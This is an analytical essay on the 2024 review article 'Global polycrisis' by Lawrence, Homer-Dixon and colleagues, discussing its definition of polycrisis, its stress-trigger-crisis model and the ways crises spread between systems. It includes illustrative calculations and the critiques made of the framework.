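# The 2024 article "Global polycrisis" by Lawrence, Homer-Dixon, Janzwood and colleagues

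## The article, its authors and its definition of a global polycrisis

*Global polycrisis* (2024), by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed review article about how crises in different global systems cause and worsen one another. The authors use "polycrisis" for a situation in which several crises, such as a pandemic, a war and a run of extreme weather, each change the course of the others. They define the term, model how a crisis starts in one system, classify the routes by which crises spread, and argue that the world is in a polycrisis now. The journal *Global Sustainability* received the manuscript on 20 June 2023 and published it on 17 January 2024, after a revision in December.

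Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and Scott Janzwood work at the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Victoria, Canada, which Homer-Dixon founded. Johan Rockström directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Jonathan Donges works there too and has a second post at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Ortwin Renn works at the Research Institute for Sustainability, also in Potsdam. According to the contribution statement, Lawrence and Homer-Dixon developed the framework and wrote the text with input from the others, and Janzwood edited.

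Janzwood contributed more to the definition than that suggests. As the institute's research director, Janzwood was first author of *What Is a Global Polycrisis?*, an April 2022 discussion paper written with Homer-Dixon, which gave a rather different definition. Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon then wrote a second version, which the 2024 article cites for its own definition.

### The word before 2024

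The French philosopher and sociologist Edgar Morin and co-author Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in *Homeland Earth*, which came out in English in 1999. They used it only briefly, for entangled problems in which no single threat mattered most. The South African sociologist Mark Swilling applied it in 2013 to global crises that "defy reduction to a single cause", and argued that the connections between them multiply their total effect. Scholars of the European Union later narrowed the word from global crises to European ones, using it for the debt crisis, the arrival of refugees from Syria, Brexit and the rise of the far right. In 2018 Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, announced that the Union had "turned the page" on its polycrisis.

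Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, popularized the word "polycrisis" in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He quoted Janzwood and Homer-Dixon's definition in a passage reproduced on the P2P Foundation's *Polycrisis* page. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, half the delegates seemed to be using the word and others were already tired of it. The historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis an illusion. Gideon Rachman of the *Financial Times* asked whether the word meant anything beyond a lot of bad things happening at once, some of which affect others. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood replied in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, a newspaper article of February 2023, that it could and should mean more. Rachman's question is fair, and the 2024 article is in effect a long answer to it. Its authors grant that "polycrisis" had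 become a buzzword and try to give it some content.

### The definition, piece by piece

Lawrence and colleagues define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems ...".

"Global polycrisis" defines a crisis as a sudden event or series of events that significantly harms the wellbeing of a large number of people in a fairly short time. Older meanings of the word centre on a decision or turning point. For the ancient Greeks, a crisis was the moment when an illness turned towards recovery or death, and in modern politics it is an alarming situation that could change the course of history. Lawrence and colleagues leave out the turning point and define a crisis by its harm, partly for political reasons. Leaders who declare a crisis, over migration for instance, can move an issue out of ordinary politics and into national security, and the authors hope that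 a definition tied to facts about harm will make the word harder to abuse. They call the definition precise enough to support objective criteria. That may be true, but they don't propose any criteria or give numbers for "significantly", "large" and "short".

The authors follow Donella Meadows and Diana Wright in defining a system as a collection of elements whose connections create a whole with qualities of its own. A system is global when its elements, its connections and the whole extend over virtually all of humanity or the planet. Elements can include server farms, ice sheets, species, people, institutions and worldviews. The authors distinguish eight global systems by function, and offer the list as "one plausible schema" for dividing up a messy reality.

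"Global polycrisis" divides the world into systems only loosely. Its main map of current crises covers six: health, environment, economy, transportation, international security, and social order and governance. Food, energy and information appear as systems elsewhere in the text, bringing the total to nine. Lawrence's companion commentary, *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* (2024), also gives nine examples, and the Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) lists climate and ecology separately. Where an analyst draws the boundaries between systems affects whether something counts as a polycrisis. For example, a drought that kills a forest is an event within one system if climate and ecology are grouped together, but a crisis that has spread to a second system if they are separate.

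"Causal entanglement" means that the crises cause or alter one another, whether through shared causes, one-way influence or loops. The authors' definition differs from that of the *Collins Dictionary*, which counts several simultaneous catastrophes as a polycrisis. The authors don't hold that everything is connected to everything else. Several global polycrises could occur at once in separate sets of systems, though the authors speculate that these would tend to merge. The damage to humanity's prospects could be immediate mass casualties or a long decline in the quality of life.

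The authors conclude that because the crises are entangled, they "cannot be resolved individually". This conclusion is stronger than the definition supports. If a war raises food prices but food prices have no effect on the war, a policy aimed only at ending the war can also relieve the food crisis. The conclusion looks much safer where each crisis worsens the other.

### What travels between systems

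The authors use the term "vectors" for what must travel from one place to another for a crisis in the first to affect the second. They name four kinds: energy, matter, information and biota, meaning viruses and living organisms. They define information very broadly, to include genetic code, news feeds, money, laws and ideologies.

A hurricane can involve all four vectors. Its wind and rain disperse kinetic energy. Floodwater, which is matter, inundates towns and creates conditions in which pathogens spread, and news of the disaster may provoke panicked and unhelpful responses. Harm can also occur when a vector stops moving, for example when a power cut leaves households exposed to a hard winter.

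Vectors move along conduits. Some conduits are human-made, such as telecommunication networks, pipelines, electrical grids, shipping and air routes, supply chains and the financial system. Others are natural, such as the links between parts of the climate. For example, when an infected passenger takes a long-haul flight, the vector is biota and the conduit is the air route.

This classification rules out very little, because it is hard to think of an influence that wouldn't travel as energy, matter, information or organisms. The list is more useful as a prompt for working out how a particular crisis spread from one system to another.

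### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

Much of the framework comes from research on systemic risk, to which Renn has contributed a good deal. Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, such as the banking system, rather than one part of it, such as a single bank. The authors take two ideas from this research, that a disruption in one part of a system can spread quickly through all of it and that it can then spill over into other systems. Janzwood and Homer-Dixon give the example of a drought in one region that leads to food shortages in another, which set off unrest and violence.

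Lawrence and colleagues distinguish a polycrisis from systemic risk in three ways. Risk concerns harm that might happen, whereas a polycrisis consists of chains of cause and effect that are already doing harm. A polycrisis also involves several systems, while researchers generally assume that a systemic risk arises from one or two. Finally, the systemic-risk literature highlights the complexity of risks, but Lawrence and colleagues attribute that complexity to the systems that produce the risks.

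The main difference between a systemic risk and a polycrisis is whether the harm is possible or actual. The number of systems involved is a matter of degree, and the drought example already spreads from weather to food to politics. The difference in complexity is mostly one of emphasis. In April 2022, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon still treated a polycrisis as a kind of risk. They defined a global polycrisis as three or more interacting systemic risks "with the potential to cause" a runaway failure of Earth's natural and social systems, one that irreversibly and catastrophically degrades humanity's prospects.

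The idea of severity in the definition came from work on global catastrophic risks, which could kill roughly 10 to 25 percent of humanity or bring down civilization. An existential risk could extinguish humanity altogether. In the 2024 article, a polycrisis could become as severe as either but doesn't have to.

| Concept | Where it starts | Possible or actual harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | One or two systems | Possible | Typically short of catastrophe, probably reversible |
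| Global catastrophic risk | Usually a single threat | Possible | 10–25% of humanity dead, or civilization collapsed |
| Existential risk | Usually a single threat | Possible | Human extinction |
| Global polycrisis, in Janzwood and Homer-Dixon | Three or more systems | Possible | Irreversible and catastrophic |
| Global polycrisis, in Lawrence and colleagues | Multiple systems | Actual | "Significantly" degraded prospects |

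### Three hard cases

"Global polycrisis" defines a crisis in a way that excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The authors accept this in a footnote, where they say the standoff created an acute risk of a crisis, nuclear war, that never came. Their position is consistent, but everyday usage also covers threatened harm, as Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) acknowledge in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, a guide to the institute's approach. Under the definition, a polycrisis that someone is still trying to prevent has to be described as a risk.

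Lawrence and colleagues concede that two systems in crisis are technically enough for a polycrisis, but add that analysts can handle a pair without the concept and that the combinations explode from three systems upwards. Yet two systems allow two one-way influences, three allow six, and eight allow only fifty-six. The numbers become unmanageable only if analysts count every possible group, since eight systems contain 247 groups of two or more. Three is a convenient threshold, and the authors don't keep to it themselves, since one of their examples is a pandemic that overloads healthcare, which then makes the pandemic worse.

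The authors give an asteroid impact as an example of a catastrophic threat that differs from a polycrisis, because a polycrisis necessarily involves several crisis events. Lawrence adds that an asteroid comes from outside global systems, while polycrisis analysis looks for dangers that develop within and between them. An impact that killed everyone at once would leave no further crises to interact. A smaller impact is less clear-cut. Dust that ruined harvests for several years could bring down trade and public order, and each collapse could deepen the others. The definition does not exclude that aftermath merely because its first cause came from space.

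### How much harm, and compared with what?

The authors admit that their threshold of harm is "somewhat ambiguous" and leave it for others to refine. They have also changed it over time. *A Call for An International Research Program* (2022), written in December 2021 by Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues, including five of the article's six authors, described a global polycrisis as a single macro-crisis of runaway failures that irreversibly degrades humanity's prospects. By 2024 "irreversibly" had become "significantly". The guide by Lawrence and colleagues, edited by Janzwood and published that April, uses "major human harm" in its glossary and degraded prospects in its summary. These aren't equivalent, since a war can do major harm without much changing humanity's long-run prospects.

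The lower bar in the 2024 definition allows the authors to say that the world is in a global polycrisis, which under the 2021 definition was something to avert. Events, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine, also account for part of this change.

The claim that entangled crises cause harms "different from, and usually greater than, the sum" of those they would cause separately is hard to test. Researchers can observe the harm that two linked crises do together, but not the harm each would have done without the link. To estimate that, they have to imagine a world whose systems were less interconnected, and such a world would differ in many other ways. Diseases would travel more slowly, but a country with a failed harvest would also find it harder to import grain. If one crisis simply caused the other, the second would not have happened alone, so its separate harm would be zero. The joint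 harm would then exceed the sum merely because there was a second crisis, which is not evidence that the crises amplified each other.

The definition of a polycrisis, like most causal claims in social science, rests on a comparison with something that didn't happen. Yet "Global polycrisis" commends its definition of crisis for relying on "actual – rather than counterfactual – occurrences". The authors added that sentence after the June 2023 preprint, *Global Polycrisis*, by Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues. The praise is fair for a single crisis, where one can count the dead and the unemployed (though even there, excess deaths are a counterfactual figure), but not for a polycrisis.

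Lawrence, Homer-Dixon, Janzwood and colleagues hold that causation requires a real mechanism connecting cause and effect, as well as correlation. A researcher could therefore establish entanglement by tracing the mechanism through which one crisis affected another. This wouldn't show how much worse the two crises were together. Homer-Dixon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that today's crises do "far greater harm together" than they would in isolation, but they gave no estimate of the difference.

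### Capitalism and Malthus

Some critics complain that intersecting crises are nothing new. Farwa Sial objects, in Lawrence and colleagues' summary, that the word "polycrisis" obscures the capitalist interests at the root of the world's troubles. Sial's essay, "Whose polycrisis?", appeared on the Developing Economics website in January 2023. Two months earlier, Güney Işikara had argued similarly on the same site that terms which stress complexity "conceal the culprit", by which Işikara meant capitalist relations as a whole.

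The article offers the critics only a thin direct reply, that disputes about new words risk distracting everyone from the shared goal of understanding the crises. Lawrence responds more fully in a commentary. Lawrence suspects that the critics see capitalism as too monolithic and oversimplify a wide variety of causes, but agrees that blaming "the system" can hide people's actions and interests, and concedes that the article "merely hints" at the politics of global crises.

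The central question is whether the crises have one fundamental cause. Lawrence writes that a polycrisis has none, but this doesn't follow from the definition, since crises with a common cause could still worsen one another. Sial's thesis that one economic order is weakening many systems at once would fit inside the framework as a hypothesis. The authors partly agree with Sial. They hold that neoliberal arrangements have made the global economy more uniform and more tightly connected, increased inequality and damaged the ecosphere. But they say much less about who built those arrangements and who profits from them, so that part of the objection stands.

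Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international relations, wrote in *Vox* a day after Sial and, by the authors' account, called polycrisis arguments neo-Malthusian. They define this as overemphasizing population growth and resource depletion, and reply that Drezner misrepresents the arguments, but don't explain why. They have a good case on population, because their list of current stresses, the slow processes that weaken a system, includes inequality, debt, climate heating and ecological degradation but not population growth, and the demographic trend they use as an example is ageing.

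The same list includes "increasing resource scarcities," and the authors argue that extracting the remaining fossil fuels takes more and more energy. In their view, the present polycrisis is unprecedented partly because of humanity's consumption and pollution, and partly because of global connectivity, which has little to do with Malthus. Whether they overemphasize resources depends on how much harm scarcity causes relative to the other items on the list, and they don't assign weights to any of them.

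## How a crisis arises within one system

Lawrence and colleagues propose that a crisis arises in a system when slow-moving stresses interact with one or more fast-moving trigger events. Over years or decades, the stresses weaken the feedbacks that hold the system within its usual range. The trigger then pushes the system out of that range, and the resulting instability harms a large number of people. The Cascade Institute calls this the stress-trigger-crisis model.

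### Stresses and triggers

"Global polycrisis" distinguishes three kinds of stress. Pressures are forces that build up for a long time and then release suddenly, like the strain along a geological fault before an earthquake, or a community's grievances before a revolt. Contradictions are processes that undermine themselves. Lawrence and colleagues think the neoliberal global economy does this by threatening the social and environmental stability it depends on. Vulnerabilities are pathways to failure that a system develops as it grows more complex, such as the tight links between banks that hold similar assets. These kinds can overlap. A government's rising debt, for example, puts pressure on its budget and is also a vulnerability for the banks that lent to it.

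A trigger event, such as a price spike, a large bankruptcy or a political uprising, is usually local and hard to predict. In their April 2024 guide, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. Some come from another system, such as a jump in oil prices that stops farmers from planting. Others seem random, and the guide's example is the Tunisian fruit vendor who set himself on fire and sparked the Arab Spring.

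The distinction between slow stresses and fast triggers is rough. The article measures triggers in days and months, while the guide measures them in seconds to weeks. The guide also compares a stress and a trigger to months of drought followed by lightning, although months would be too short for a stress on either document's timescale.

In its diagram of the model, "Global polycrisis" puts a multiplication sign between the stresses and the trigger. The sign means that a crisis requires both, because a product is zero when either factor is zero, and that the trigger multiplies the impact of the stresses.

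### The ball and the basin

A second diagram shows the system as a ball on a hilly landscape. The ball's horizontal position stands for the state of the system, and lower ground is more stable. Small disturbances constantly jostle the ball, but it tends to roll back towards the bottom of its valley, or basin of attraction. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a shock the system would once have absorbed can now push the ball out.

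This picture comes from research on ecosystem resilience. Brian Walker, C. S. Holling and colleagues used such landscapes in 2004, as did Carl Folke and colleagues, including Walker, Marten Scheffer and Johan Rockström, in 2010. According to Scheffer's work on critical transitions, a system can flip abruptly because the feedbacks that used to dampen a change start to reinforce it.

In *Synchronous Failure* (2015), Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues applied these ideas to global crises. They described how several stresses can interact within one system of people and nature until its behaviour shifts, and how simultaneous shifts in several systems can then produce a much larger crisis. Folke, Scheffer and Rockström were among the co-authors, so the 2024 model can be traced directly to ecology.

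### A worked illustration

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not in the article, makes the picture more exact. Let the height of the landscape at state x be

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − s·x

where s is the amount of stress. Suppose the system rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and starts at the bottom of the left-hand basin. A trigger is a sudden push to the right.

| Stress s | Height of the barrier | Distance to its top | Effect of a push of 0.8 |
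|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | The system rolls back |
| 0.2 | About 0.08 | About 0.67 | The system tips into the right-hand basin |
| About 0.385 | 0 | 0 | The left-hand basin has gone |

The same push is harmless in the first case and tips the system in the second, which is the article's main point. The third case doesn't fit well with the article's multiplication sign, which implies that a crisis needs both stress and a push. Once s passes 0.385, stress alone moves the system to the right.

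"Global polycrisis" addresses this by counting the last increment of a stress as the trigger. Its example is the final bit of warming that flips part of the climate system into a new state. In the illustration, the trigger would be the last tiny rise in s. But every stress that ends in a crisis has a last increment, so the claim that a trigger is necessary is close to true by definition, and no crisis could be evidence against it.

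The other half, that stress is necessary, has a similar problem. A push of 1.2 would tip the system even with no stress (s = 0). Lawrence and colleagues could reply that every real system is under some stress. This is probably right, but it makes the claim very hard to refute. The guide doesn't count a shock as a trigger event if a resilient system absorbs it, which makes the claim even harder to refute.

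In the basin picture, the combined effect of stress and a shock looks more like addition with a threshold. At s = 0.2, stress has reduced the original distance of 1.0 by 0.33, leaving 0.67, which is less than the push of 0.8. It is still a useful and testable claim that the more stressed a system is, the smaller the shock that can tip it. This can be true even if neither stress nor a shock is strictly necessary for a crisis.

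### A crisis as an incomplete transition

A critical transition is a system's shift from one basin to another. Lawrence and colleagues define a systemic crisis as an incomplete critical transition, in which the system has left one basin but hasn't yet settled in another. A systemic crisis has three defining properties: the system is out of equilibrium, it got there fairly suddenly, and the instability does significant harm to people.

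This is narrower than the article's opening definition of a crisis, which requires only sudden harm to many people. An earthquake that killed 50,000 people would meet the opening definition, but not the later one unless it also pushed some system out of equilibrium and the instability itself did serious harm.

A crisis ends when the system settles. It can return to its old basin, but if that basin is still shallow, another crisis is likely. The Cascade Institute interprets the Covid-19 pandemic this way in its 2025 report on global stresses. Health systems returned roughly to their previous state, but with more burnt-out staff and more vaccine misinformation. Alternatively, the system can settle in a new basin, which may be better or worse for people than the old one.

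The ball-and-basin diagram is less helpful for explaining a long crisis. A ball that leaves one basin will normally roll into the next. For a system to wander between basins for years, which "Global polycrisis" allows, new shocks would have to keep hitting it or the landscape would have to keep changing. Both seem plausible for the world economy, but the basic diagram leaves out these causes of instability.

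### The financial crisis and slavery

Lawrence and colleagues apply the model to the financial crisis of 2008–09. They identify two main stresses. Trade was growing worldwide in opaque financial products backed by overvalued housing, and large financial institutions were becoming more dependent on one another because they owned so many of the same products. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a cascade of defaults. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the major commercial banks, cut interest rates and injected huge amounts of money. Lawrence and colleagues argue that the world economy then settled into a new equilibrium of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until the pandemic.

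The example fits the model well, but much depends on the analyst's choices. Lehman collapsed in September 2008, while the institute's guide and 2025 report date the crisis from 2007. If the crisis had already begun, Lehman's failure made it worse but can't have triggered it. The trigger must have come earlier, perhaps in the American subprime mortgage market. It's also unclear how to tell a new basin from a damaged version of the old one, since low growth and low interest rates are compatible with both.

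All crises involve harm, but a system's normal state can be harmful too. Slavery caused immense suffering for centuries without being a crisis as Lawrence and colleagues define the term. They say that it did so through its "lamentable stability and resilience", and they say the same of imperialism.

It follows that resilience isn't always good, nor is stress always bad. In the model's terms, a growing abolitionist movement was a stress on slavery, and a war that ended slavery could be a crisis. The guide advises people who want to change an undesirable system to weaken the feedbacks that maintain it while building up a better alternative for the system to settle into. It also warns that a system displaced from a bad equilibrium may end up in a worse one.

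### Measuring the depth of a basin

The model can make predictions only if analysts can tell that a basin is shallow before the system leaves it. Otherwise they could infer the shallowness from the crisis and then use it to explain the same crisis. Lawrence and colleagues call the landscape a visual metaphor and give no procedure for measuring a basin's depth.

One possible measure of a system's resilience is how quickly it recovers from small shocks. In the worked illustration, the rate of return to the bottom of the basin falls from 2.0 at s = 0 to about 1.3 at s = 0.2, and reaches zero where the basin disappears. Ecologists call this decline critical slowing down. The Cascade Institute's 2025 report similarly treats slower and more expensive recovery as the sign that a system has lost resilience.

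Recovery from shocks is much harder to assess in a society than in the equation. Comparable shocks are rare, and recovery depends on how people respond as well as on the system itself. Banks recovered after 2008, for example, partly because central banks supported them. The result also depends on what the analyst measures, since economic output may recover quickly while employment or trust in government doesn't. The diagram combines all of these variables on a single horizontal axis.

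Another option is to look at a system's structure. The 2025 report draws on complexity research to argue that systems with varied, loosely connected parts tend to change gradually, whereas uniform, densely connected ones are prone to collapse. An analyst can at least count the crops or suppliers a food system relies on. Such counts can suggest that a basin is shallow, but they don't measure how large a shock the system would survive.

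### Five properties and deep uncertainty

The article lists five properties of global systems that help produce polycrises and make them difficult to manage. One is that many causes operate at once and sometimes strengthen one another, which makes it hard to trace an effect to its source.

Another is nonlinearity, meaning that effects can be out of proportion to their causes. In the illustration, raising s from 0 to 0.3 moves the system's resting point only from −1 to about −0.79, but raising s just past 0.385 sends the system to about 1.15.

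"Global polycrisis" describes the third property, hysteresis, as the difficulty of reversing a flip. If the system tips at s = 0.2 and the stress then disappears, the system stays in the right-hand basin. To return it, someone would have to push it back by more than 1.0 or reverse the stress until s fell below −0.385. The article also says that a return is often impossible, which may be true of an extinct species but isn't true of hysteresis in general.

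The remaining properties are permeable boundaries and "black swan" outcomes. Causes cross the borders between countries, sectors and scientific disciplines. Extreme events are more common than a bell curve would predict, but leaders face pressure to focus on immediate and probable risks.

Together, these properties create deep uncertainty, in which people may be unable to agree on how the system works or to put reliable probabilities on what it will do. They can no longer learn by trial and error. A fishing fleet that takes too many fish may do well every year until the stock collapses, when it is too late to fish less. Lawrence and colleagues argue that this failure to learn makes the public less willing to pay to reduce risks. Managers also downplay problems outside their expertise, governments leave the cost of solutions to others, and competing policy advice erodes trust.

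"Global polycrisis" adds that research can reduce some but not all of this uncertainty, citing Janzwood's 2022 work on the subject. Janzwood takes a Bayesian view, in which uncertainty is a person's lack of confidence. On this view, the five properties are reasons for analysts to be less confident, and analysts have to judge case by case whether more research would help.

*The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space*, a reply in the same journal, proposes that polycrisis researchers adopt methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty. These methods are generally used to find policies that do tolerably well across many possible futures, instead of the best policy for one forecast. This seems a sensible addition, because the model can explain why a system might tip but can't predict when it will.

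### Tracking stresses instead of triggers

The Cascade Institute applied the model in its 2025 report for the financial industry. The report identifies 14 global stresses acting on nine systems and suggests indicators for tracking each stress. A stress must be a process rather than a single event, last for years or decades, span several continents or affect most of humanity, and demonstrably weaken a system's ability to recover. The authors chose the 14 after surveying other organizations' risk reports. The institute's preliminary list had 12, without separate entries for toxic pollution and economic inequality.

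Climate heating is the easiest stress to measure. According to the report, the average temperature in 2024 was 1.54°C above pre-industrial levels, and the rate of warming has risen from 0.18°C per decade in 1970–2010 to 0.27°C per decade since.

"Global polycrisis" treats inequality as a worsening stress, which is reasonable if what matters is unrest within countries. Since 1990, inequality has grown within countries that are home to two-thirds of the world's people. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which on the article's scale runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all the income. For humanity as a whole, however, it fell from 69.4 in 1988 to around 60, the lowest in a century.

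Temperature and the Gini coefficient track the load on a system but not how much more it can take. They also don't measure how quickly or easily the system recovers, which is the report's test of resilience. The report counts 12 stresses on the economy and four on energy, but warns that these numbers don't capture how much stress each system is under.

The institute tracks stresses because they develop slowly and over large areas, so analysts can monitor and model them, whereas the time and place of a trigger are largely random. It also argues that if stresses keep getting worse, some trigger will almost inevitably arrive. In 2023, during Canada's worst wildfire season on record, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires. The institute calls this "trigger fixation" and says it lets leaders avoid responsibility for the underlying causes, such as climate change and poor forest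 management.

The argument is strong for wildfires, where preventing one spark leaves many others. It's weaker when triggers are rare. If a dangerous virus jumps to humans only once in several decades, preventing that jump could avert a pandemic for a long time, even if hospitals remain fragile.

The report partly accounts for this by including the transfer of diseases from animals to humans among its 14 stresses. But growing contact with animals mostly makes triggers more frequent rather than making a basin shallower. Less contact with wild animals would reduce the number of shocks, and better-funded hospitals would make each one less dangerous.

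## How crises spread from one system to another

The stress-trigger-crisis model explains how one system tips into crisis. To explain the links between systems, Lawrence and colleagues again draw on ecology, mainly *Cascading regime shifts within and across scales* (2018) by Rocha, Peterson and colleagues. Ecologists call a critical transition, such as a rainforest turning into dry savannah, a regime shift.

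### Regime shifts that set off others

Rocha and colleagues described each of 30 types of regime shift as a network of causes. Each link needed support from at least one scientific paper, according to *Contagious collapses*, a summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the lead author's institute. The researchers then looked for connections between the networks and found at least one "plausible structural interdependence" in 45% of the possible pairs, or about 196 out of 435.

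Rocha and colleagues were interested in two kinds of connection between regime shifts. In a domino effect, one regime shift leads to another. For example, nutrient pollution can deplete the oxygen in coastal water, which can leave nearby coral reefs more vulnerable to warming. In a hidden feedback, two regime shifts influence each other, which a researcher who studies one at a time would miss. As a control, they looked at regime shifts that only share a driver. Climate change can damage both tropical reefs and the Arctic, so the two may change together even if neither affects the other.

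The 45% figure measures how often a connection is plausible, not how often one regime shift has caused another. It also comes from ecology, so it can't be assumed to hold for pairs such as finance and health. The domino effects were often marine and tended to be fast and local, whereas a global polycrisis needs links that span the planet.

Lawrence and colleagues kept the term "domino effects" but renamed hidden feedbacks "inter-systemic feedbacks" and shared drivers "common stresses". They also reclassified shared drivers from the control case to one of three causal pathways that entangle crises.

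### Can a common stress entangle crises?

An ageing population could strain both hospitals and the economy enough to put both in crisis. If neither crisis affects the other, resolving one doesn't change the other, and the total harm is just the sum of the two. Such crises are causally entangled only in a loose sense, and they don't support the claim in "Global polycrisis" that entangled crises usually do more harm together than they would separately.

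The harms could still compound if they fall on the same people. Someone who loses a job and can't get medical treatment may suffer more than two people who each have one of these problems. The two crises could also compete for the same emergency budget. But in both cases the household or the budget provides a further link between the crises, so the common stress doesn't entangle them by itself. A common stress seems to make entanglement more likely, because it weakens several systems over the same period.

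Common stresses still matter for policy, since reducing one can protect several systems at once. The Stockholm Resilience Centre gives the example of controlling sediment, nutrient run-off and fishing, which would lower the risk of oxygen loss in coastal lagoons and of regime shifts on nearby reefs.

### Six kinds of interaction

Lawrence and colleagues also distinguish six ways the stresses, triggers and crises of different systems can interact. They call these a "grammar" that researchers can use to form hypotheses. Inter-systemic feedbacks are combinations of the six.

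| Interaction | The article's example | Closest pathway | Added by the authors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common stress | An ageing population burdens healthcare and shrinks the workforce | Common stress | No |
| Common trigger | Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions set off crises in energy and food | Common stress | Yes |
| Interacting stresses | Food insecurity leaves the poor less to spend on education, which deepens poverty and so worsens food insecurity | Common stress | Yes, but see below |
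| A stress causes a trigger | Climate heating disrupts habitats, which makes it likelier that a virus jumps from animals to people | Domino effect | Yes |
| A crisis affects another system's stresses or triggers | Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response triggered inflation | Domino effect | No |
| A crisis affects another crisis | A security crisis diverts resources from climate action, while the climate crisis intensifies conflict | Domino effect, or feedback if it runs both ways | No |

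Lawrence and colleagues count interacting stresses among their own additions, but they also list them under the common-stress pathway they took from Rocha and colleagues. The June 2023 preprint, the Cascade Institute's *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis*, helps explain the overlap. It had only three interactions, one of which covered both common and interacting stresses. The authors later split that interaction in two but left the description of the pathway unchanged. Their April 2024 guide lists four interactions, with no separate entry for common triggers.

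Some events fit more than one row. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the example of a common trigger, but a war is also a crisis in the international security system, so its effects on energy and food could equally count as domino effects. In the examples of food insecurity and climate conflict, effects run in both directions, which makes them small feedback loops.

### From the pandemic to inflation

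The article's first worked example is a diagram of domino effects that links Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change. The diagram begins with a stress, growing contact between people and animals, which led to a trigger, the transfer of a virus to humans. Another stress, rapid global transport, helped turn the outbreak into a pandemic.

The pandemic disrupted supply chains, which combined with existing economic stresses to cause global inflation. Russia's war made the shortages worse and, together with the sanctions, set off the energy and food crises. Climate change also contributes to other crises, because heating brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals that can carry new diseases. Other crises can in turn slow the response to climate change, as when a security crisis draws money and attention away from climate policy.

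The middle of this chain is the best supported. The pandemic interrupted production and shipping, and energy and grain prices jumped after the invasion, though economists disagree about how much of the inflation came from government spending. The first link is less certain, because scientists haven't settled whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory. A laboratory accident would change the trigger but not the rest of the chain.

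In the guide, Lawrence and colleagues suggest that inflation could lead to bank failures and then to a global financial crisis. These last links are conjecture, and the article itself describes the future outcomes on the diagram as "somewhat speculative".

### From economic turmoil to violence

Lawrence and colleagues use loops in their second worked example because a timeline can't show a crisis that feeds back into its own causes. They build up the loops in four stages.

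1. Economic turmoil creates grievances that populist leaders use to win power and weaken the rule of law. Their nationalist policies cut the country off from the world economy. This deepens the turmoil, which they blame on foreigners or internal enemies.
2. These governments withdraw from international cooperation. Their own countries and others lose some of the benefits of trade, which adds to the turmoil.
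3. Weaker cooperation slows action on climate change. Extreme weather drives migrants towards richer countries, where their arrival increases support for nationalism.
4. The reaction against migrants turns violent, and extreme weather contributes to civil wars and conflicts over food and water. The violence creates more refugees and more economic turmoil.

"Global polycrisis" presents the first stage as having already happened in Venezuela, Nicaragua, Russia, Turkey, Zimbabwe, Myanmar and Sri Lanka. It doesn't trace the stage step by step in any of them, and some fit it poorly. In Myanmar, the army seized power in a coup in 2021. In Sri Lanka, economic collapse led protesters to drive the nationalist president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, from office in 2022.

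The second stage is a generalization about how such governments behave. The third is a forecast for "the decades ahead", and much of the fourth is about what could happen. "Global polycrisis" describes these loops as "certainly not inevitable". Long loops are also fragile. If a loop has six links and each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only about 26%. Alternative routes between the same crises would raise that figure.

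### How a loop amplifies harm

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not in the article, shows how much harm a loop can add, such as the one between a pandemic and overloaded hospitals. Suppose the first shock does 1 unit of harm, and each round of the loop returns a fraction g of the harm done in the round before. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At g = 0.5, the total is twice the first shock. At g = 0.9 it is 10 times the first shock, and at 0.95 it is 20 times, so a small error in estimating g for a strong loop changes the result a lot. Once g reaches 1, the sum has no limit. The crisis then grows until something outside the calculation stops it, as when a virus runs out of people to infect.

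With two systems, g is the strength of the link in one direction multiplied by the strength in the other. If there is no return link, g is zero. A one-way domino effect therefore spreads harm to a second system but doesn't amplify the crisis in the first.

Lawrence and colleagues warn of a dilemma in which governments can't resolve either of two crises without first resolving the other. In the calculation, however, halving the strength of either link cuts g from 0.9 to 0.45 and the total from 10 to about 1.8. A government could therefore start by weakening a link, for example by protecting hospital staff from infection, before it has resolved either crisis. The loop between a pandemic and hospitals can complete a round in weeks, while the loop through climate policy takes decades, which leaves much more time to intervene.

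### Do crises dampen one another?

Some critics object that crises often dampen one another or prompt cooperation. Economies and political systems have buffers, and facing several pressures at once can lead people to solutions that help with more than one problem. Pandemic lockdowns temporarily reduced carbon emissions, for example, and investment in renewable energy rose in some areas near Fukushima after the 2011 nuclear disaster. Critics also suspect that people tend to see connections between weakly related events.

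Lawrence and colleagues concede that one crisis "may on occasion dampen another", as when a stock market crash knocks out a communication system and so slows the panic. They believe feedbacks more commonly escalate crises, but they don't count cases of either kind, and such an odd example makes dampening look rarer than it may be. A fair count would be difficult because when one crisis prompts a reform that prevents another, nobody lists the crisis that didn't happen.

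Dampening can greatly reduce the total harm. If a loop returns 0.9 of the harm in each round and a buffer removes 0.4, the returned share, g, falls to 0.5 and the total drops from 10 times the initial harm to 2 times. The loop diagrams in the guide show only amplifying feedbacks, so an analyst who relied on them could badly overestimate the danger. Lawrence and colleagues add that more advanced versions can include dampening feedbacks.

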